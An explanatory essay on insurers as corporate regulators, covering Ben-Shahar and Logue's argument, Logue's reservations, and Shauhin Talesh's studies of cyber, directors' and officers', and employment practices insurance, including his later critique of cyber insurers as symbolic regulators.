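# Shauhin Talesh on the benefits and dangers of insurance companies as corporate regulators

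## The case for letting insurers regulate companies

Insurance companies pay for losses, but many also tell their customers how to behave. They inspect factories, give discounts for sprinklers and turn away applicants who seem too risky. Legal scholars call this "insurance as regulation" because insurers, like government regulators, steer conduct. They do so through prices, policy terms, inspections and advice. Shauhin Talesh, a professor of law and sociology at the University of California, Irvine, studies what happens when insurers advise companies on how to comply with the law. In a 2017 article, he found that insurers sometimes help, sometimes change nothing and sometimes weaken the law. Other scholars had been more hopeful. *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), by the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, made the boldest case for their view.

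### How insurance works, and how it can make people careless

An insurance contract moves a risk from the customer to the insurer. The customer pays a premium, usually for a year of cover, and the insurer promises to pay for certain losses. Only a few customers suffer a loss in any one year, so everyone's premiums together can pay for those losses. First-party insurance covers the customer's own losses, such as a burned house. Liability insurance covers what the customer owes to other people, such as a pedestrian the customer ran over, and generally pays for the customer's lawyers too. The policy, which is the text of the contract, normally sets a limit (the most the insurer will pay) and a deductible (the first part of each loss, which the customer pays). It also lists exclusions, which are kinds of loss the insurer will not pay for, usually including deliberate harm.

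Underwriting is the insurer's assessment of an applicant's risk, which it uses to decide whether to offer cover and at what price. Insurers rely on application forms, which are often long, and on checks such as a medical test for life insurance or a site survey for pollution cover. An insurer that charged everyone the same price without assessing their risk would lose its careful customers to a rival with better prices. The average loss among the remaining customers would rise, and the insurer would have to raise its premium.

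All insurance has a problem called moral hazard. As Frank Easterbrook, an American appeals judge, wrote in 2003, "when someone else pays the tab, the insured will take additional risks".

In an invented example, a firm faces a 10% chance each year of a $1 million loss, so its expected loss is $100,000 a year. A safeguard that costs $20,000 a year would halve that chance, cutting the expected loss to $50,000 a year. For simplicity, the firm's insurance policy covers the whole loss, and the insurer has no overheads and makes no profit.

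| The firm's position | Yearly cost without the safeguard | Yearly cost with it | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninsured | $100,000 on average | $70,000 on average | Installs it |
| Insured at a flat premium of $100,000 | $100,000 | $120,000 | Does without it |
| Insured, with $50,000 off the premium for the safeguard | $100,000 | $70,000 | Installs it |

The uninsured firm spends $20,000 to save $50,000. Under the flat premium, the insurer would get that $50,000 and the firm would get nothing for its $20,000, so the firm doesn't have to be reckless to skip the precaution. The discount returns the saving to the firm, which then takes the same precaution as an uninsured firm but no longer has to worry about losing $1 million.

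A deductible could also give the firm a reason to install the safeguard, but only if it were very large. The safeguard lowers the chance of a loss by five percentage points, so the firm would have to bear $400,000 of the loss before the safeguard paid for itself, and it would then give up much of the protection it was buying. In *Encouraging Insurers to Regulate*, a follow-up he wrote alone, Logue (2015) says that deductibles work best for precautions that are cheap and very effective. For other precautions, the insurer needs to offer a discount. To set a sensible one, it has to know how much the safeguard lowers the chance of a loss and whether the firm has installed it.

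### Information and competition

Ben-Shahar and Logue think that insurers often know these things or can find out. In the table, insurance with a good discount only gets the firm back to where it would have been without insurance. They argue that insurance can do better than that, because many people and firms don't know which precautions are worth the money. An uninsured firm buys the safeguard only if somebody there has worked out that it halves the risk. A homeowner knows whether the house has sprinklers, but probably not how much sprinklers reduce the expected damage. The insurer is more likely to know, because it has seen thousands of fires. In their account, insurance gives people who are vaguely worried about being sued a specific list of things to do.

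Proponents ask whether insurers regulate better than agencies and courts, not whether they regulate perfectly, and they have a low opinion of both alternatives. Agencies inspect only a small sample of what they oversee, and the firms they oversee often outpace them. They also do not earn more for performing well or lose business to competitors for performing badly. Courts see only what the parties bring them, and most disputes end in a crude settlement.

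Insurers collect risk data because they cannot price a policy without it. They get it at underwriting and when claims come in, and they pool it through industry rating bureaus, which matters most to small insurers with little data of their own. An insurer that misjudges a hazard also loses money and may go out of business, whereas an agency that makes the same mistake does not bear the resulting losses.

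Competition gives insurers a motive to prevent losses. If an insurer finds a precaution that saves more than it costs, it can require the precaution, cut the premium by more than the customer spends on it, and take customers from its rivals. Even without rivals, an insurer would have some reason to prevent losses, because once the customer has paid the premium, the insurer keeps whatever it doesn't pay out in claims. *Using Insurance to Regulate Food Safety* (2022), an essay in The Regulatory Review, adds that more inspections strain an agency's fixed budget, while an insurer that covers more farms collects more premiums and can use them to pay its inspectors.

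### The tools

Price is the most basic tool. A premium that varies with risk works like a pollution tax. The customer pays in advance for the harm its activity is likely to cause, and can pay less by causing less. Ben-Shahar and Logue like this partly because it leaves people a choice. A government mandate requires the same sprinkler in every building, even where it does little good. With a premium discount, owners can install sprinklers if they can do so cheaply, or pay the higher premium if the expense would ruin them.

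Insurers can also refuse cover, which is blunter. Where nobody can operate without insurance, the insurer decides who operates. Logue gives the example of buying a house, since most people need a mortgage to buy one and must have home insurance to get the mortgage. Most states forbid driving without liability cover, and doctors and engineers will struggle to practise without it.

Policy conditions let an insurer influence how customers behave after it has accepted them. Most policies require customers to take reasonable steps to limit the damage after an accident, or lose their cover. An insurer can also inspect the premises and make following its recommendations a condition of the policy.

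Insurers coach their customers on safety as well as requiring or subsidising safety investments. Those that cover employers for workplace injuries advise them on how to lay out the workplace and train staff. Pollution insurers send engineers to look at how a landfill is built. Car insurers often take 20% off the premium for Lojack, a transmitter that helps the police find a stolen car, according to the Cato Institute's condensed version of the 2012 article. Ben-Shahar and Logue chose Lojack because it deters thieves in general, which also benefits other people's cars, and an insurer with many customers has a reason to pay for that wider benefit while a single owner has none. The example is weaker than they suggest, because the owner and the insurer together receive less than 10% of the device's social benefit, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary *Lojack Benefits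 All Car Owners in its Area*. The rest goes to other car owners, many of whom have a different insurer.

Safety codes are the oldest of the insurers' tools. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), seventy-five fire insurers met in New York in 1866 to form a trade association that worked out how fires start and pressed for reforms to prevent them. In 1894, the engineer William Henry Merrill Jr. founded the testing body UL to study the new hazards of electricity and write standards. Builders, courts and lawmakers later accepted many of the insurers' fire codes as the state of the art.

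The last tool is investigating claims after a loss. The law requires drivers to take reasonable care, a standard that is hard to apply to thousands of collisions a week. Claims adjusters use cruder rules. In a rear-end collision they presume that the driver behind was at fault, and in a crash at a junction they blame the driver who turned left across the traffic. Insurers also use investigations to check what people wrote on their applications. Checking every answer in advance would cost a great deal, so insurers tend to believe applicants and then look closely at the few who claim. If an answer was materially false and the insurer relied on it, the insurer can cancel the policy and pay nothing, which gives applicants who know this a reason to tell the truth.

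### Cars and houses

Car insurers use most of these tools at once. Premiums vary with the model of car, the driver's record, the miles driven and sometimes the way the customer drives. The industry also pays for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests new cars and publishes ratings. Ben-Shahar and Logue say these ratings are often stricter than the federal government's and cover more, including the strength of the roof in a rollover. Buyers read the ratings, and manufacturers redesign cars to score better.

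How well this works depends on which insurer pays. In most American states, the driver at fault owes compensation, and that driver's liability insurer pays it. A minority of states have no-fault systems, in which injured people claim mainly from their own insurer. Under no-fault, a heavy sport-utility vehicle looks like a good risk because it protects the people inside it, and the insurer has no reason to charge for the harm it does to people in a smaller car. A liability insurer must pay for that harm, so it charges more to insure the heavy vehicle. The two authors deduce from these incentives, and present it as a deduction, that drivers will make safer choices where they are liable for the harm they do.

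Home insurance matters for a different reason, which is that government does rather little. Buyers cannot tell whether a roof will hold in a hurricane. Local governments set building codes, which builders lobby to keep lenient. Insurers give discounts for smoke detectors and sprinklers, and in Florida for storm shutters, anchored frames, and metal clips that hold the roof to the walls. They have also built a research facility where they test houses with artificial wind, fire, water and hail.

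Insurers can also regulate indirectly. The industry grades each community on its building code and how seriously it enforces it, and insurers may use the grades to set premiums. A town that neglects inspections can therefore raise its residents' premiums, which gives local politicians a reason to care about building codes even in years without a hurricane.

Most of this evidence shows that insurers have the tools and use them, but not how many accidents they prevent. The best number in Ben-Shahar and Logue's survey concerns underground fuel tanks, whose owners had relied on government funds to pay for cleaning up leaks. When a change in the law moved owners to private insurance, with premiums that depended on the tank and its record, accidents fell by more than 20%. In Michigan alone, the change was estimated to have prevented 3,000 leaks over eight years and saved $400 million. This is close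 to a real-world version of the last two rows of the table, but it covers only one kind of tank, with known precautions that an insurer can check. In an admiring review, *Insurance as Safety Regulator*, Catherine Sharkey (2012) observed that some of Ben-Shahar and Logue's claims had yet to be tested, and that insurers' part in managing risk probably varies with the type of insurance and the state of the market.

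### The authors' reservations, and when insurers need a push

Ben-Shahar and Logue concede that the profit motive does not solve every problem and that some insurance does make people careless. They also see a danger that an insurer investigating claims might exploit a question it had deliberately worded vaguely on the application form, calling the answer false after a loss and refusing to pay. They think courts can deal with this by penalising insurers that act in bad faith. In their survey, they collect cases in which insurance makes people safer, and do not try to count how often it makes people less safe.

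Logue was more guarded in 2015. After setting out the case for insurers as regulators, he called it "the most optimistic version" and listed its limits. Insurers can raise the price or withdraw cover, but they cannot compel anyone. Many hardly adjust their premiums to customers' choices, because the information costs too much. An insurer that ignores its customers' conduct leaves moral hazard unchecked. And since most policies last a year, insurers have little reason to care about losses that will arrive after the customer has left.

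Logue was also puzzled that insurers so seldom inspect a customer and order specific changes, since their information should equip them to do so. Some officials at large insurers told him they feared lawsuits. In most American states, anyone who takes on a safety inspection owes reasonable care to the people it should protect, so a worker injured by a machine may be able to sue the insurer that inspected it badly. An insurer can avoid this risk by never inspecting. In one case Logue describes, a baler manufacturer employed no safety engineers because it relied on its insurer's inspections. The court held that the insurer could be liable and threw out a clause in the policy that disclaimed any such duty. Logue could not establish how far this fear explains insurers' restraint, because the insurers hold the data.

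In his analysis, whether and how the law should encourage insurers depends on how much of the possible harm the policy covers. An insurer that must pay for all of it already has every reason to inspect well, so the threat of a lawsuit adds no incentive. Insurers have less reason to prevent harm when a customer has a small policy and few assets. Suppose the invented firm has almost no assets and a policy limit of $300,000, and the $1 million loss is an injury to other people. The safeguard now saves the insurer only $15,000 a year, less than the $20,000 it costs, so the insurer cannot offer a discount big enough to pay for it. The victims bear most of the loss.

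Logue proposes protecting insurers from suits over their inspections, but only if a court finds that the customer's cover was adequate for the risk. Insurers would then be free to inspect and would have a reason to sell larger policies. He prefers this to a legal duty to regulate, which might lead insurers to drop risky customers and would leave judges second-guessing safety engineers. He admits that whether the benefit of more inspections would outweigh the harm from more careless ones is an empirical question, and that he is relying on intuition.

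In a footnote citing Talesh, he raises a different worry, which larger policies would not address. A liability insurer gains whenever its customers become harder to sue. They may do so by taking more care, or by learning to describe the same conduct in ways that a court will accept. The second does not protect the people they might harm.

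## Talesh's three cases: the good, the bad and the ugly

Ben-Shahar and Logue drew most of their examples from physical hazards such as fires, car crashes and leaking tanks. In his 2017 article, *Insurance Companies as Corporate Regulators*, Talesh looked at cover for data breaches and lawsuits, where much of what an insurer can offer is legal advice. He compared three kinds of insurance that companies buy. Using labels from the title of a western, he called cyber insurance good, directors' and officers' insurance bad, and employment practices liability insurance ugly. He had done the fieldwork on cyber and employment insurance himself, but relied on two other law professors, Tom Baker and Sean Griffith, for directors' and officers' insurance.

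### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurance covers a company's own losses, and its liability to others, from data breaches and cyberattacks. A company that loses its customers' data has to find out how the attackers got in and what they took. It also has to work out whom to notify, and by 2017 nearly every American state had its own law on that. Many companies had nobody on staff who could do either job.

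Insurers could help because they had seen many breaches, while a typical customer had seen none. They offered to check a customer's security and scan its network for weaknesses. After a breach, they supplied lawyers to deal with the notification laws and forensic experts to reconstruct the attack from the traces it left on computers. Talesh concluded that cyber insurers did much more than pay claims and were helping companies protect data and comply with privacy law.

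He based this on interviews with people in the industry, observation at its conferences, and documents. Of the conference panels he attended, 70% mentioned or promoted such services. That is good evidence that insurers offered the services and that people in the industry valued them, or at least thought they would sell. It doesn't show that breaches fell, because Talesh didn't compare customers that used the services with similar companies that didn't. The count of panels also doesn't show how many customers ever ran the scan. He withdrew much of his praise in *Insuring Cyberinsecurity* (2025).

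### Directors' and officers' insurance

Directors' and officers' insurance covers a company and its leaders against lawsuits over how they ran it, mainly suits by shareholders. If executives hide bad news and the share price collapses when the news comes out, shareholders may sue, and the insurer pays for the lawyers and most likely a settlement.

Baker and Griffith's *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance* (2007) gives three reasons from economic theory to expect these insurers to monitor their customers. Monitoring would control moral hazard. It would also give shareholders something for their money, since many of them already spread this risk by holding shares in many companies and don't need insurance to do it. And an insurer that must pay for misconduct has a reason to catch it early, which gives it an advantage over other possible monitors.

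Baker and Griffith interviewed underwriters, brokers and others in the business to see whether this happened, and found that it did not. Insurers did not make cover depend on preventive measures. Only one of the underwriters and brokers they interviewed could recall a public company changing a practice because an insurer urged it to. When a company was sued, insurers let it choose its own lawyers and did not manage the claim, according to a summary in Insurance Journal (2007), a trade publication. Property and workers' compensation insurers, by contrast, do make cover conditional on preventing losses, according to the same summary.

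Part of the explanation is that managers choose the insurance but shareholders pay for it. Baker and Griffith concluded that managers buy it for self-serving reasons. A manager who wants protection from lawsuits has little reason to prefer the insurer that would interfere most.

Competition made things worse, because an underwriter who demanded changes in how a company was run could lose the company's business to a rival who demanded none. This was especially true in a soft market, when insurers compete hard for customers with low prices and lax terms. Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that competition pushes insurers to prevent losses, because customers want the lower premium that results. That argument is much weaker when the person choosing the insurer doesn't pay the premium and would rather be left alone. It is also harder to say what prevents a shareholder lawsuit than what prevents a fire,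 so an insurer would have trouble proving that its advice was worth following.

Pricing could still have encouraged companies to take precautions, as the discount did in the invented example of the safeguard. But according to *Failed Governance* (2018), an essay on Baker and Griffith's later book, they found that premiums did not really vary with risk. That leaves companies close to the flat premium in the example, under which the insured firm skips the precaution.

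Talesh's "bad" case therefore involves harm as well as a missed opportunity. Shareholder suits are supposed to give managers a reason to serve shareholders. Baker and Griffith pointed out that the insurance weakens that reason because it pays for the suits and does nothing to control the conduct behind them.

### Employment practices insurance

Employment practices liability insurance covers employers against claims of discrimination, harassment, wrongful dismissal and similar wrongs. Insurers first sold it in 1991 because most other business policies excluded such claims. By the time of Talesh's study *Legal Intermediaries* (2015), the number of insurers selling it had grown from five to more than fifty-five. American employers were paying about $1.6 billion a year for it, and most large employers had it.

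Unlike the passive insurers that Baker and Griffith had found, these insurers gave employers a great deal of advice. Talesh objects to the content of much of it. He calls these insurers legal intermediaries, meaning that they tell the people bound by a law what compliance means.

Talesh asked 43 people in the industry for formal, recorded interviews, but the vast majority declined. Over two years he went to four national conferences, each a three-day hotel event with about 45 to 65 attendees, and held 29 informal interviews there, lasting five to thirty minutes. He also analysed four webinars, three industry guides and three claim-prevention manuals, which insurers rarely publish. This material showed what the industry was telling employers, but he had no data on whether employers followed the advice, or on whether insured employers discriminated more or less than others.

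#### How a duty became a risk

Talesh found that the industry's conferences and manuals began by describing employment discrimination law as vague and forever changing. On a panel about disability law, speakers said everyone, including insurers, struggled to know what the key terms meant. Speakers then warned of lawsuits. A webinar trainer estimated that an employer with 100 workers could expect one every three years. "I wouldn't let my daughter run a lemonade stand without EPLI," said one panellist, referring to employment practices liability insurance. Finally, speakers recommended buying the policy and using the services that came with it. Talesh found that panels and webinars followed this order almost uniformly.

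Such a session presents discrimination as a legal risk, and a sensible business owner keeps the cost of it down. Legislators and judges talk about discrimination as a wrong that employers must stop committing. Talesh argues that employers who hear only the insurers' version may aim instead to lose fewer lawsuits, which they can do by treating people fairly but also in other ways.

#### Punitive damages

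Courts award punitive damages on top of compensation, to punish especially bad conduct. Many states forbid companies to insure against them, since a company is barely punished if someone else pays. The number is uncertain. In *Legal Intermediaries*, Talesh cites a 2012 trade survey for about twenty-five states, but in *A New Institutional Theory of Insurance* (2015), he quotes the same year's survey for a count of sixteen.

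The vast majority of these insurers offered the cover. They got around the bans with a "most favorable venue" clause, which sets which state's law governs whether punitive damages are insurable. The broad version selects whichever applicable law most favours cover. A narrower version lists certain states, and if any of them allows the cover, the insurer must apply that state's law.

Suppose a jury awards a worker $200,000 in compensation and $300,000 in punitive damages, in a state that forbids insuring punitive damages. Under the clause, the insurer applies another state's law and pays the $300,000, which the employer would otherwise have to pay itself. Large companies can also buy a parallel policy in Bermuda or London, where state insurance law does not apply. A webinar trainer described this option as "more guaranteed, but more cumbersome and expensive", which implies that the clause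 alone may fail.

The employer still pays a deductible, and Talesh acknowledges in his notes that insurers raise the premiums of employers with more claims. But the employer is punished later and less severely than the jury intended.

#### Advice on managing staff

A performance improvement plan is a written warning that tells an employee what is wrong with their work, what they must do about it, and what will happen if they don't. Employers commonly use one before dismissing somebody, and federal agencies have to. Panellists at the conferences routinely advised against using these plans for employees who might be dismissed, especially those who had already made a complaint. One panellist said that 80% of people who receive a plan lose their jobs, and that jurors see the plan as a set-up.

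Talesh objects that employees may lose a useful protection because of how it would look at a trial. If the panellist's figure is right, most plans do not save the employee's job, but one in five apparently does, and the others at least give notice.

The advice on supervisors is a better example of what worries him. An employer can be liable for discrimination or harassment by a supervisor, which gives it a reason to train and watch its supervisors. In *Vance v. Ball State University* (2013), the Supreme Court narrowed the meaning of "supervisor" in harassment cases. A supervisor now had to have the power to make formal decisions about the victim's job, such as dismissal, promotion or transfer, and no longer just the power to direct the victim's daily work.

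Speakers at the training sessions celebrated the decision as a victory for employers. They suggested having few supervisors, using the title sparingly and documenting who had what authority. They also discouraged employers from sending many staff to training that might make them look like supervisors. They advised employers to seek summary judgment, in which a judge decides the case without a trial, more often when workers sued. An employer that took all this advice would be harder to sue, and the people directing the daily work would have less training in how to treat those under them. Logue's footnote had warned that liability insurers could gain this way.

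Sometimes the speakers did not discuss prevention at all. Workplace bullying is generally lawful in the United States unless the victim belongs to a group that discrimination law protects, but lawyers had begun to bring bullying cases under other legal claims, such as defamation and assault. A panellist reassured the audience about these cases: "Don't worry. EPLI has a catch all for these situations."

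#### The more useful services

In Talesh's account, insurers believe that their policies and services build a healthy workplace and prevent lawsuits. He does not think that they set out to weaken civil rights law, and he concedes that some of the services may improve employers' policies.

The best candidate is the telephone hotline. Employers can call as often as they like and ask questions in confidence of employment lawyers the insurer chooses and pays. Insurers' advertising gives examples, such as whether an employer must offer sexual harassment training, and what to do when a minority employee says she was passed over for promotion because of her ethnicity and religion. A small firm that would never have paid a lawyer to answer such a question may now obey a law it didn't know about. Insurers also check employers' written policies against federal, state and local law, and supply more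 than 200 forms, policies and checklists.

He has reservations even here. One online tool lets an employer assemble a staff handbook by dragging in ready-made provisions. The result may well be better than what the employer had before, but nobody at the company has had to think about what the rules should be. The manuals and training sessions also repeatedly tell employers to build a written file on problem employees. Such a file could make managers more careful and consistent, or just make a bad decision easier to defend. Talesh's evidence cannot show which happens more often.

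#### Public bodies follow

In *A New Institutional Theory of Insurance*, Talesh also argues that public bodies adopted the insurers' view. His most detailed example is from 1997, when the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcy trustees decided that trustees could count this insurance as an "actual, necessary expense". An association of trustees worried about lawsuits had asked for the change. A subcommittee heard presentations from insurers and drew up criteria for the cover. The office's director then urged trustees to adopt formal pay policies and performance reviews, which should lower their premiums, and to attend the insurers' free classes.

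Other public bodies have bought, recommended or required the insurance. Los Angeles County and New York City's housing authority have it. The California attorney general's guide for charities says it may be advisable for those with enough employees. Charter schools in Nevada must buy it.

The Justice Department example supports Talesh well, because officials heard the insurers' case and then passed on their management advice. Most of the other examples show only that public employers also worry about lawsuits, since a county can insure itself against discrimination claims without adopting anyone's theory of discrimination.

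His evidence about courts is weaker still. He says that judges responded to the spread of employment practices insurance by interpreting its cover broadly, for example by making insurers pay for an employer's defence even where the law barred them from paying the damages. But two of the decisions he cites for this date from 1984 and 1985, several years before anyone sold such a policy, so those judges cannot have been responding to its spread.

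### When insurers can be trusted to regulate

Talesh concludes from comparing his cases that three conditions affect whether an insurer will regulate well: whether the company's interests align with the public's, whether the company lacks expertise and wants advice, and whether the insurer is preventing harm or interpreting law. The table applies these conditions to each case.

| | Cyber | Directors' and officers' | Employment practices |
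|---|---|---|---|
| Company's interests and the public's | Both want fewer breaches | Managers want protection from suits meant to discipline them | Employers want fewer lawsuits, the public wants less discrimination |
| Appetite for the insurer's advice | Strong | Weak | Strong |
| What the insurer mainly does | Tries to prevent breaches and limit the damage | Pays claims | Interprets the law |
| Talesh's verdict in 2017 | Good | Bad | Ugly |

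The conditions depend on one another. Employers who bought employment cover were eager for advice, which made bad advice dangerous. A director who ignores an insurer, by contrast, does not learn from it how to avoid the law.

The line between preventing harm and interpreting law is also less clear than it appears in the table. A lawyer who tells a company after a breach whether it has to notify its customers is interpreting privacy law, and the company would usually prefer to hear that it doesn't. A bigger problem is that the only good case is based on the services insurers offered, with no measure of whether they worked. The conditions are a plausible account of where insurers are likely to go wrong, but they haven't yet been tested as an account of where insurers do well.

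Talesh also objects that insurers make their rules without public debate or a vote, which would be a problem even if their advice were sound. Workers can lobby a legislature over a discrimination bill, but they have no say in a conference panel on who should count as a supervisor, or in the template for their own staff handbook. He therefore advises public bodies not to defer to insurers' ideas of compliance without evidence that they work. For employment insurance, getting that evidence would take studies of what employers do with the advice, which he had already called for in 2015.

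## Why Talesh withdrew his praise for cyber insurers

In 2017, Talesh knew what cyber insurers offered their customers, but not how much of it customers used. He did far more fieldwork for *Insuring Cyberinsecurity*, and it made him much more pessimistic. He now calls cyber insurers "symbolic regulators", meaning they look like regulators but do little to change how companies behave.

Between about 2015 and 2022, sometimes with collaborators, Talesh recorded 70 interviews with underwriters, brokers, lawyers, security experts and risk managers, who buy insurance for companies. He went to eight national conferences and examined 60 application forms, 26 policies and more than 30 risk management services. He also bought access to a commercial database of over 90,000 cyber incident records, which brokers and insurers use, and ran 300 simulations in it.

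### Why insurers asked for so little

The market was soft for most of this period. Insurers told Talesh that if they required a company to improve its security before covering it, the company would buy from another insurer. One broker and underwriter said that whenever a new competitor arrived, prices fell and insurers dropped another question from the application form. Talesh cites a 2019 study in which Woods, Moore and Simpson found that cyber premiums had fallen over about a decade.

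Most insurers also gave no significant discount for specific improvements in security. Their customers were therefore much like the invented firm with the flat premium, which would have paid for the safeguard and got nothing back. A rival insurer could win the careful customers by offering the discount, as Ben-Shahar and Logue would expect, only if it could tell which customers were careful. Cyber insurers had poor ways of finding out.

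Talesh withdrew his praise mainly because of the insurers' application forms. Two-thirds of the 60 forms had no probing questions about security and nothing that an insurer could follow up on. Most included a question about whether the applicant had a privacy and security policy, but only two required proof. Only 17 included a question about how long the company would need to get its systems running again after an attack.

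A former chief information security officer told Talesh that a colleague had answered yes to the security questions on their company's insurance form without knowing whether it was true. The next year, the officer corrected the form, changing answers from yes to no, and warned the finance chief to expect a higher premium. The insurer lowered the premium and never asked why the answers had changed.

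Insurers did check the answers on the form after a claim, but that was too late to stop the attack. The threat of losing cover also doesn't help much when the person filling in the form doesn't know the answer.

The policies themselves gave customers little reason to take more care. None of the 26 offered an incentive for complying with privacy law. Nearly all covered fines and penalties after a breach, unless the customer had committed a crime or the law forbade the coverage. Only one excluded knowing or wilful failures to comply.

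### Scans, data and AI

Cyber insurers have few past losses to base prices on, and attackers keep changing their methods. So insurers and brokers bought technical help. Security firms scanned applicants' networks and scored them, while data companies sold records of past breaches.

Most scans examined only the parts of a network that face the internet. They could detect some out-of-date software, but not what went on inside the network or at the cloud company that stored the applicant's data. They also raised false alarms. Some companies leave a decoy open to attract attackers and watch them, and a scan may lower a company's score because of the decoy.

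Even an accurate score often had no effect. A forensic expert who worked for an insurer challenged Talesh to find one set of underwriting guidelines that used such scores to set a price or refuse cover. Some insurers didn't tell applicants about the scan, so the applicants had no chance to fix the problems it found.

Insurers were also starting to use machine learning to quote prices to small businesses almost instantly, to spot claims likely to become expensive, and to search large numbers of policies for risks they had in common. These uses save the insurer money or help it understand its own exposure, but they don't make a customer's network safer. Most interviewees, speaking mainly in 2019 and 2020, thought the use of AI in cyber insurance was still at an early stage.

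Talesh found that brokers used data to sell larger policies. In the database he bought, a broker can enter a client's industry and revenue and get a chart of losses at similar companies. He ran one simulation for a construction company with a policy limit of $1 million. Two losses exceeded that limit, one by about $550,000 and the other, an $18.6 million loss, by $17.6 million. The database showed an average excess of about $9.1 million, which would have been about $550,000 without the largest loss. Brokers said they used these charts to persuade clients to buy higher limits, and none mentioned using them to recommend lower ones.

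He concedes that including the largest loss isn't necessarily wrong. Leaving it out would be odd, since companies buy insurance partly for rare disasters. The same chart also showed that the $1 million limit would have covered 92% of the losses. The more serious problems are that an average of two losses is almost meaningless, and that some charts mixed real losses with simulated ones, with no explanation of how the database had produced the simulated ones.

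Insurers and brokers also gave small companies less attention. A company with revenue above about $250 million might get a meeting with the insurer's own engineers, while a smaller one usually got a form, perhaps a scan, and a quick quote. One broker said that a 15% commission on a small policy would not pay for anything more.

### Services that few customers used

The services insurers offered before a breach included staff training, network scans, template response plans and a few hours of consulting. More than one risk manager told Talesh that fewer than 10% of customers used them. A former broker and underwriter gave the same figure and called the services "a great marketing tool".

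Customers had various reasons for not using the services. Some feared that the insurer would use what it learned against them when they made a claim. Others thought the services were poor, or wanted evidence that they worked. Many did not expect an attack, or were too busy. Large companies often had their own security tools or suppliers. One underwriter said that customers would promise to discuss the services internally and then never reply, perhaps because they knew they had insurance to fall back on, a problem known as moral hazard.

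The services were also cheap and standardised, because insurers had to fund them from premiums. A security expert gave the example of a customer paying a $20,000 premium, which could not cover $120,000 of security. The insurer would have no reason to spend that much anyway, since it presumably expects to pay less than $20,000 a year in claims. The security might still be worth buying, because a breach also harms the people whose data the customer loses, and the insurer may not have to pay for all of that harm. Logue saw the same problem with customers whose policies were too small to cover the damage they could do.

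Customers did use the services offered after a breach. They could call a lawyer, known as a breach coach, who guided the response and often helped choose the forensic experts. The insurer also gave them access to public relations firms and credit monitoring for people whose data had been stolen. Customers liked getting these services from one place, but the help came too late to prevent the breach.

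Some lawyers complained to Talesh that insurers sent most of the legal work to a few national firms at reduced rates. The critics said these firms used junior lawyers and form letters, and gave little advice on preventing another attack. At least one of the critics had a stake, because his own firm could lose clients after a breach under the insurers' arrangements.

*Cyber Insurance and Post-Breach Services*, a theoretical study, predicts a similar split, in which a firm that buys cyber insurance usually does less to prevent a breach but more to limit the damage afterwards. The study attributes the drop in prevention to moral hazard. If that is right, better scans and services would solve only part of the problem.

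### How insurers help define the law

Talesh also wants to explain why governments kept looking to insurers for help with cybersecurity. He starts from legal endogeneity, a theory developed by the sociologist Lauren Edelman. Edelman argued that organisations help decide what the law means, rather than just obeying or breaking the law that legislators and judges make.

Her main example was the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination at work without defining it precisely. Employers responded with written policies, special offices and complaint procedures, which they ran in ways that left managers a lot of discretion. Judges came to accept these measures as evidence that an employer treated people fairly, without asking whether the measures worked. The law had become "endogenous", because part of its meaning came from the organisations it was supposed to control.

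Talesh extends the theory in two main ways. He adds insurers, which stand between the law and the companies that must obey it. And where Edelman concentrated on judges, he looks at legislatures, agencies and private bodies that set standards. His version has six stages, which a California privacy law helps to illustrate:

1. The law is vague or complicated, and the government leaves private organisations to work out the details. Since 2020, California residents have been able to sue a business over a data breach if it failed to maintain "reasonable" security, but the law doesn't define "reasonable".
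2. Companies write policies and procedures to show that they comply, and look to insurers for help. One insurer described a 14-page brochure that told companies to prepare a response plan, rehearse it and scan their systems.
3. Insurers and other advisers interpret the law in ways that suit managers, who value efficiency and freedom to make their own decisions.
4. They also treat the law as a risk, as the employment insurers did, so that avoiding lawsuits and fines becomes the main aim.
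5. They put these ideas into practice through technology. Scans, scores and security software become the normal way to show that a company takes the law seriously.
6. Public bodies accept these measures as signs of compliance without checking whether they make companies more secure.

The third, fourth and fifth stages overlap. An insurer that sends a small company a scan and a quick quote saves time, manages its own risk and uses technology at once. The sixth stage matters most to the theory, because without it insurers would be selling weak services but not changing the law.

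### Do public bodies defer to insurers?

The best example is multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity as well as a password. In February 2015, the American health insurer Anthem announced that attackers had stolen the personal information of about 79 million people. Law firms that worked with cyber insurers began telling healthcare organisations to install multi-factor authentication, although HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, did not require it. Roughly four years later, a privacy lawyer told Talesh that state attorneys general and other regulators were now asking about it, and that it had "become the standard of care".

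This supports the idea that private advisers can set a standard which officials then adopt. But it is a poor example of symbolic regulation, because multi-factor authentication makes a stolen password much less useful. The federal cybersecurity agency had listed it among the basic protections that victims of recent attacks lacked. Talesh accepts that advisers may recommend effective measures, but he objects that they often choose them by looking at what other companies do, without testing whether they work.

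His evidence on rating agencies comes from a firm that sold security analysis to insurers. Someone there told him that Standard & Poor's, which rates insurers and other companies, had put some of the firm's analysis into its reports. The firm had also helped state regulators decide how to assess cyber risks. If this is right, the regulators were judging insurers partly with the insurers' own tools. But the firm had an interest in sounding influential, and the same person said insurers still had to file traditional pricing models with the states.

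Federal bodies did praise cyber insurance. In 2011, a Commerce Department task force called it an "effective, market-driven way of increasing cybersecurity". In 2020, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a federal panel, said that a working insurance market could improve companies' risk management as much as regulation could, but admitted that insurers weren't yet achieving this. It proposed certifying insurance products, training underwriters and capping payouts when a company had failed to update its software. Those proposals would have put more pressure on insurers, so they show more optimism about insurance than deference to insurers' existing practices.

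The evidence on legislatures is weaker. Talesh discusses an Ohio law that shields companies from some liability after a breach if they follow one of five recognised security standards. He worries that regulators may simply accept companies' claims to have complied. But the standard he names comes from a federal agency, not from insurers, and a company has to prove that it qualifies for the protection.

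### What has changed since the fieldwork

The 10% figure is an estimate by a few people in the industry. Talesh also didn't compare breaches at insured companies with breaches at similar uninsured ones, so his evidence that insurers demanded little is stronger than his evidence that they had little effect on security.

He also found exceptions. At-Bay, an insurer founded by people with a background in technology, scanned its customers' systems about once a month and told them about new weaknesses. It refused to cover applicants who had left a common route for remote access open to the internet. That weakness accounted for about a quarter of other insurers' losses in 2018 and 2019 from ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays. A forensic expert at the company said that At-Bay had no losses from this weakness in those years, and that its customers made claims less than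 half as often as the industry average.

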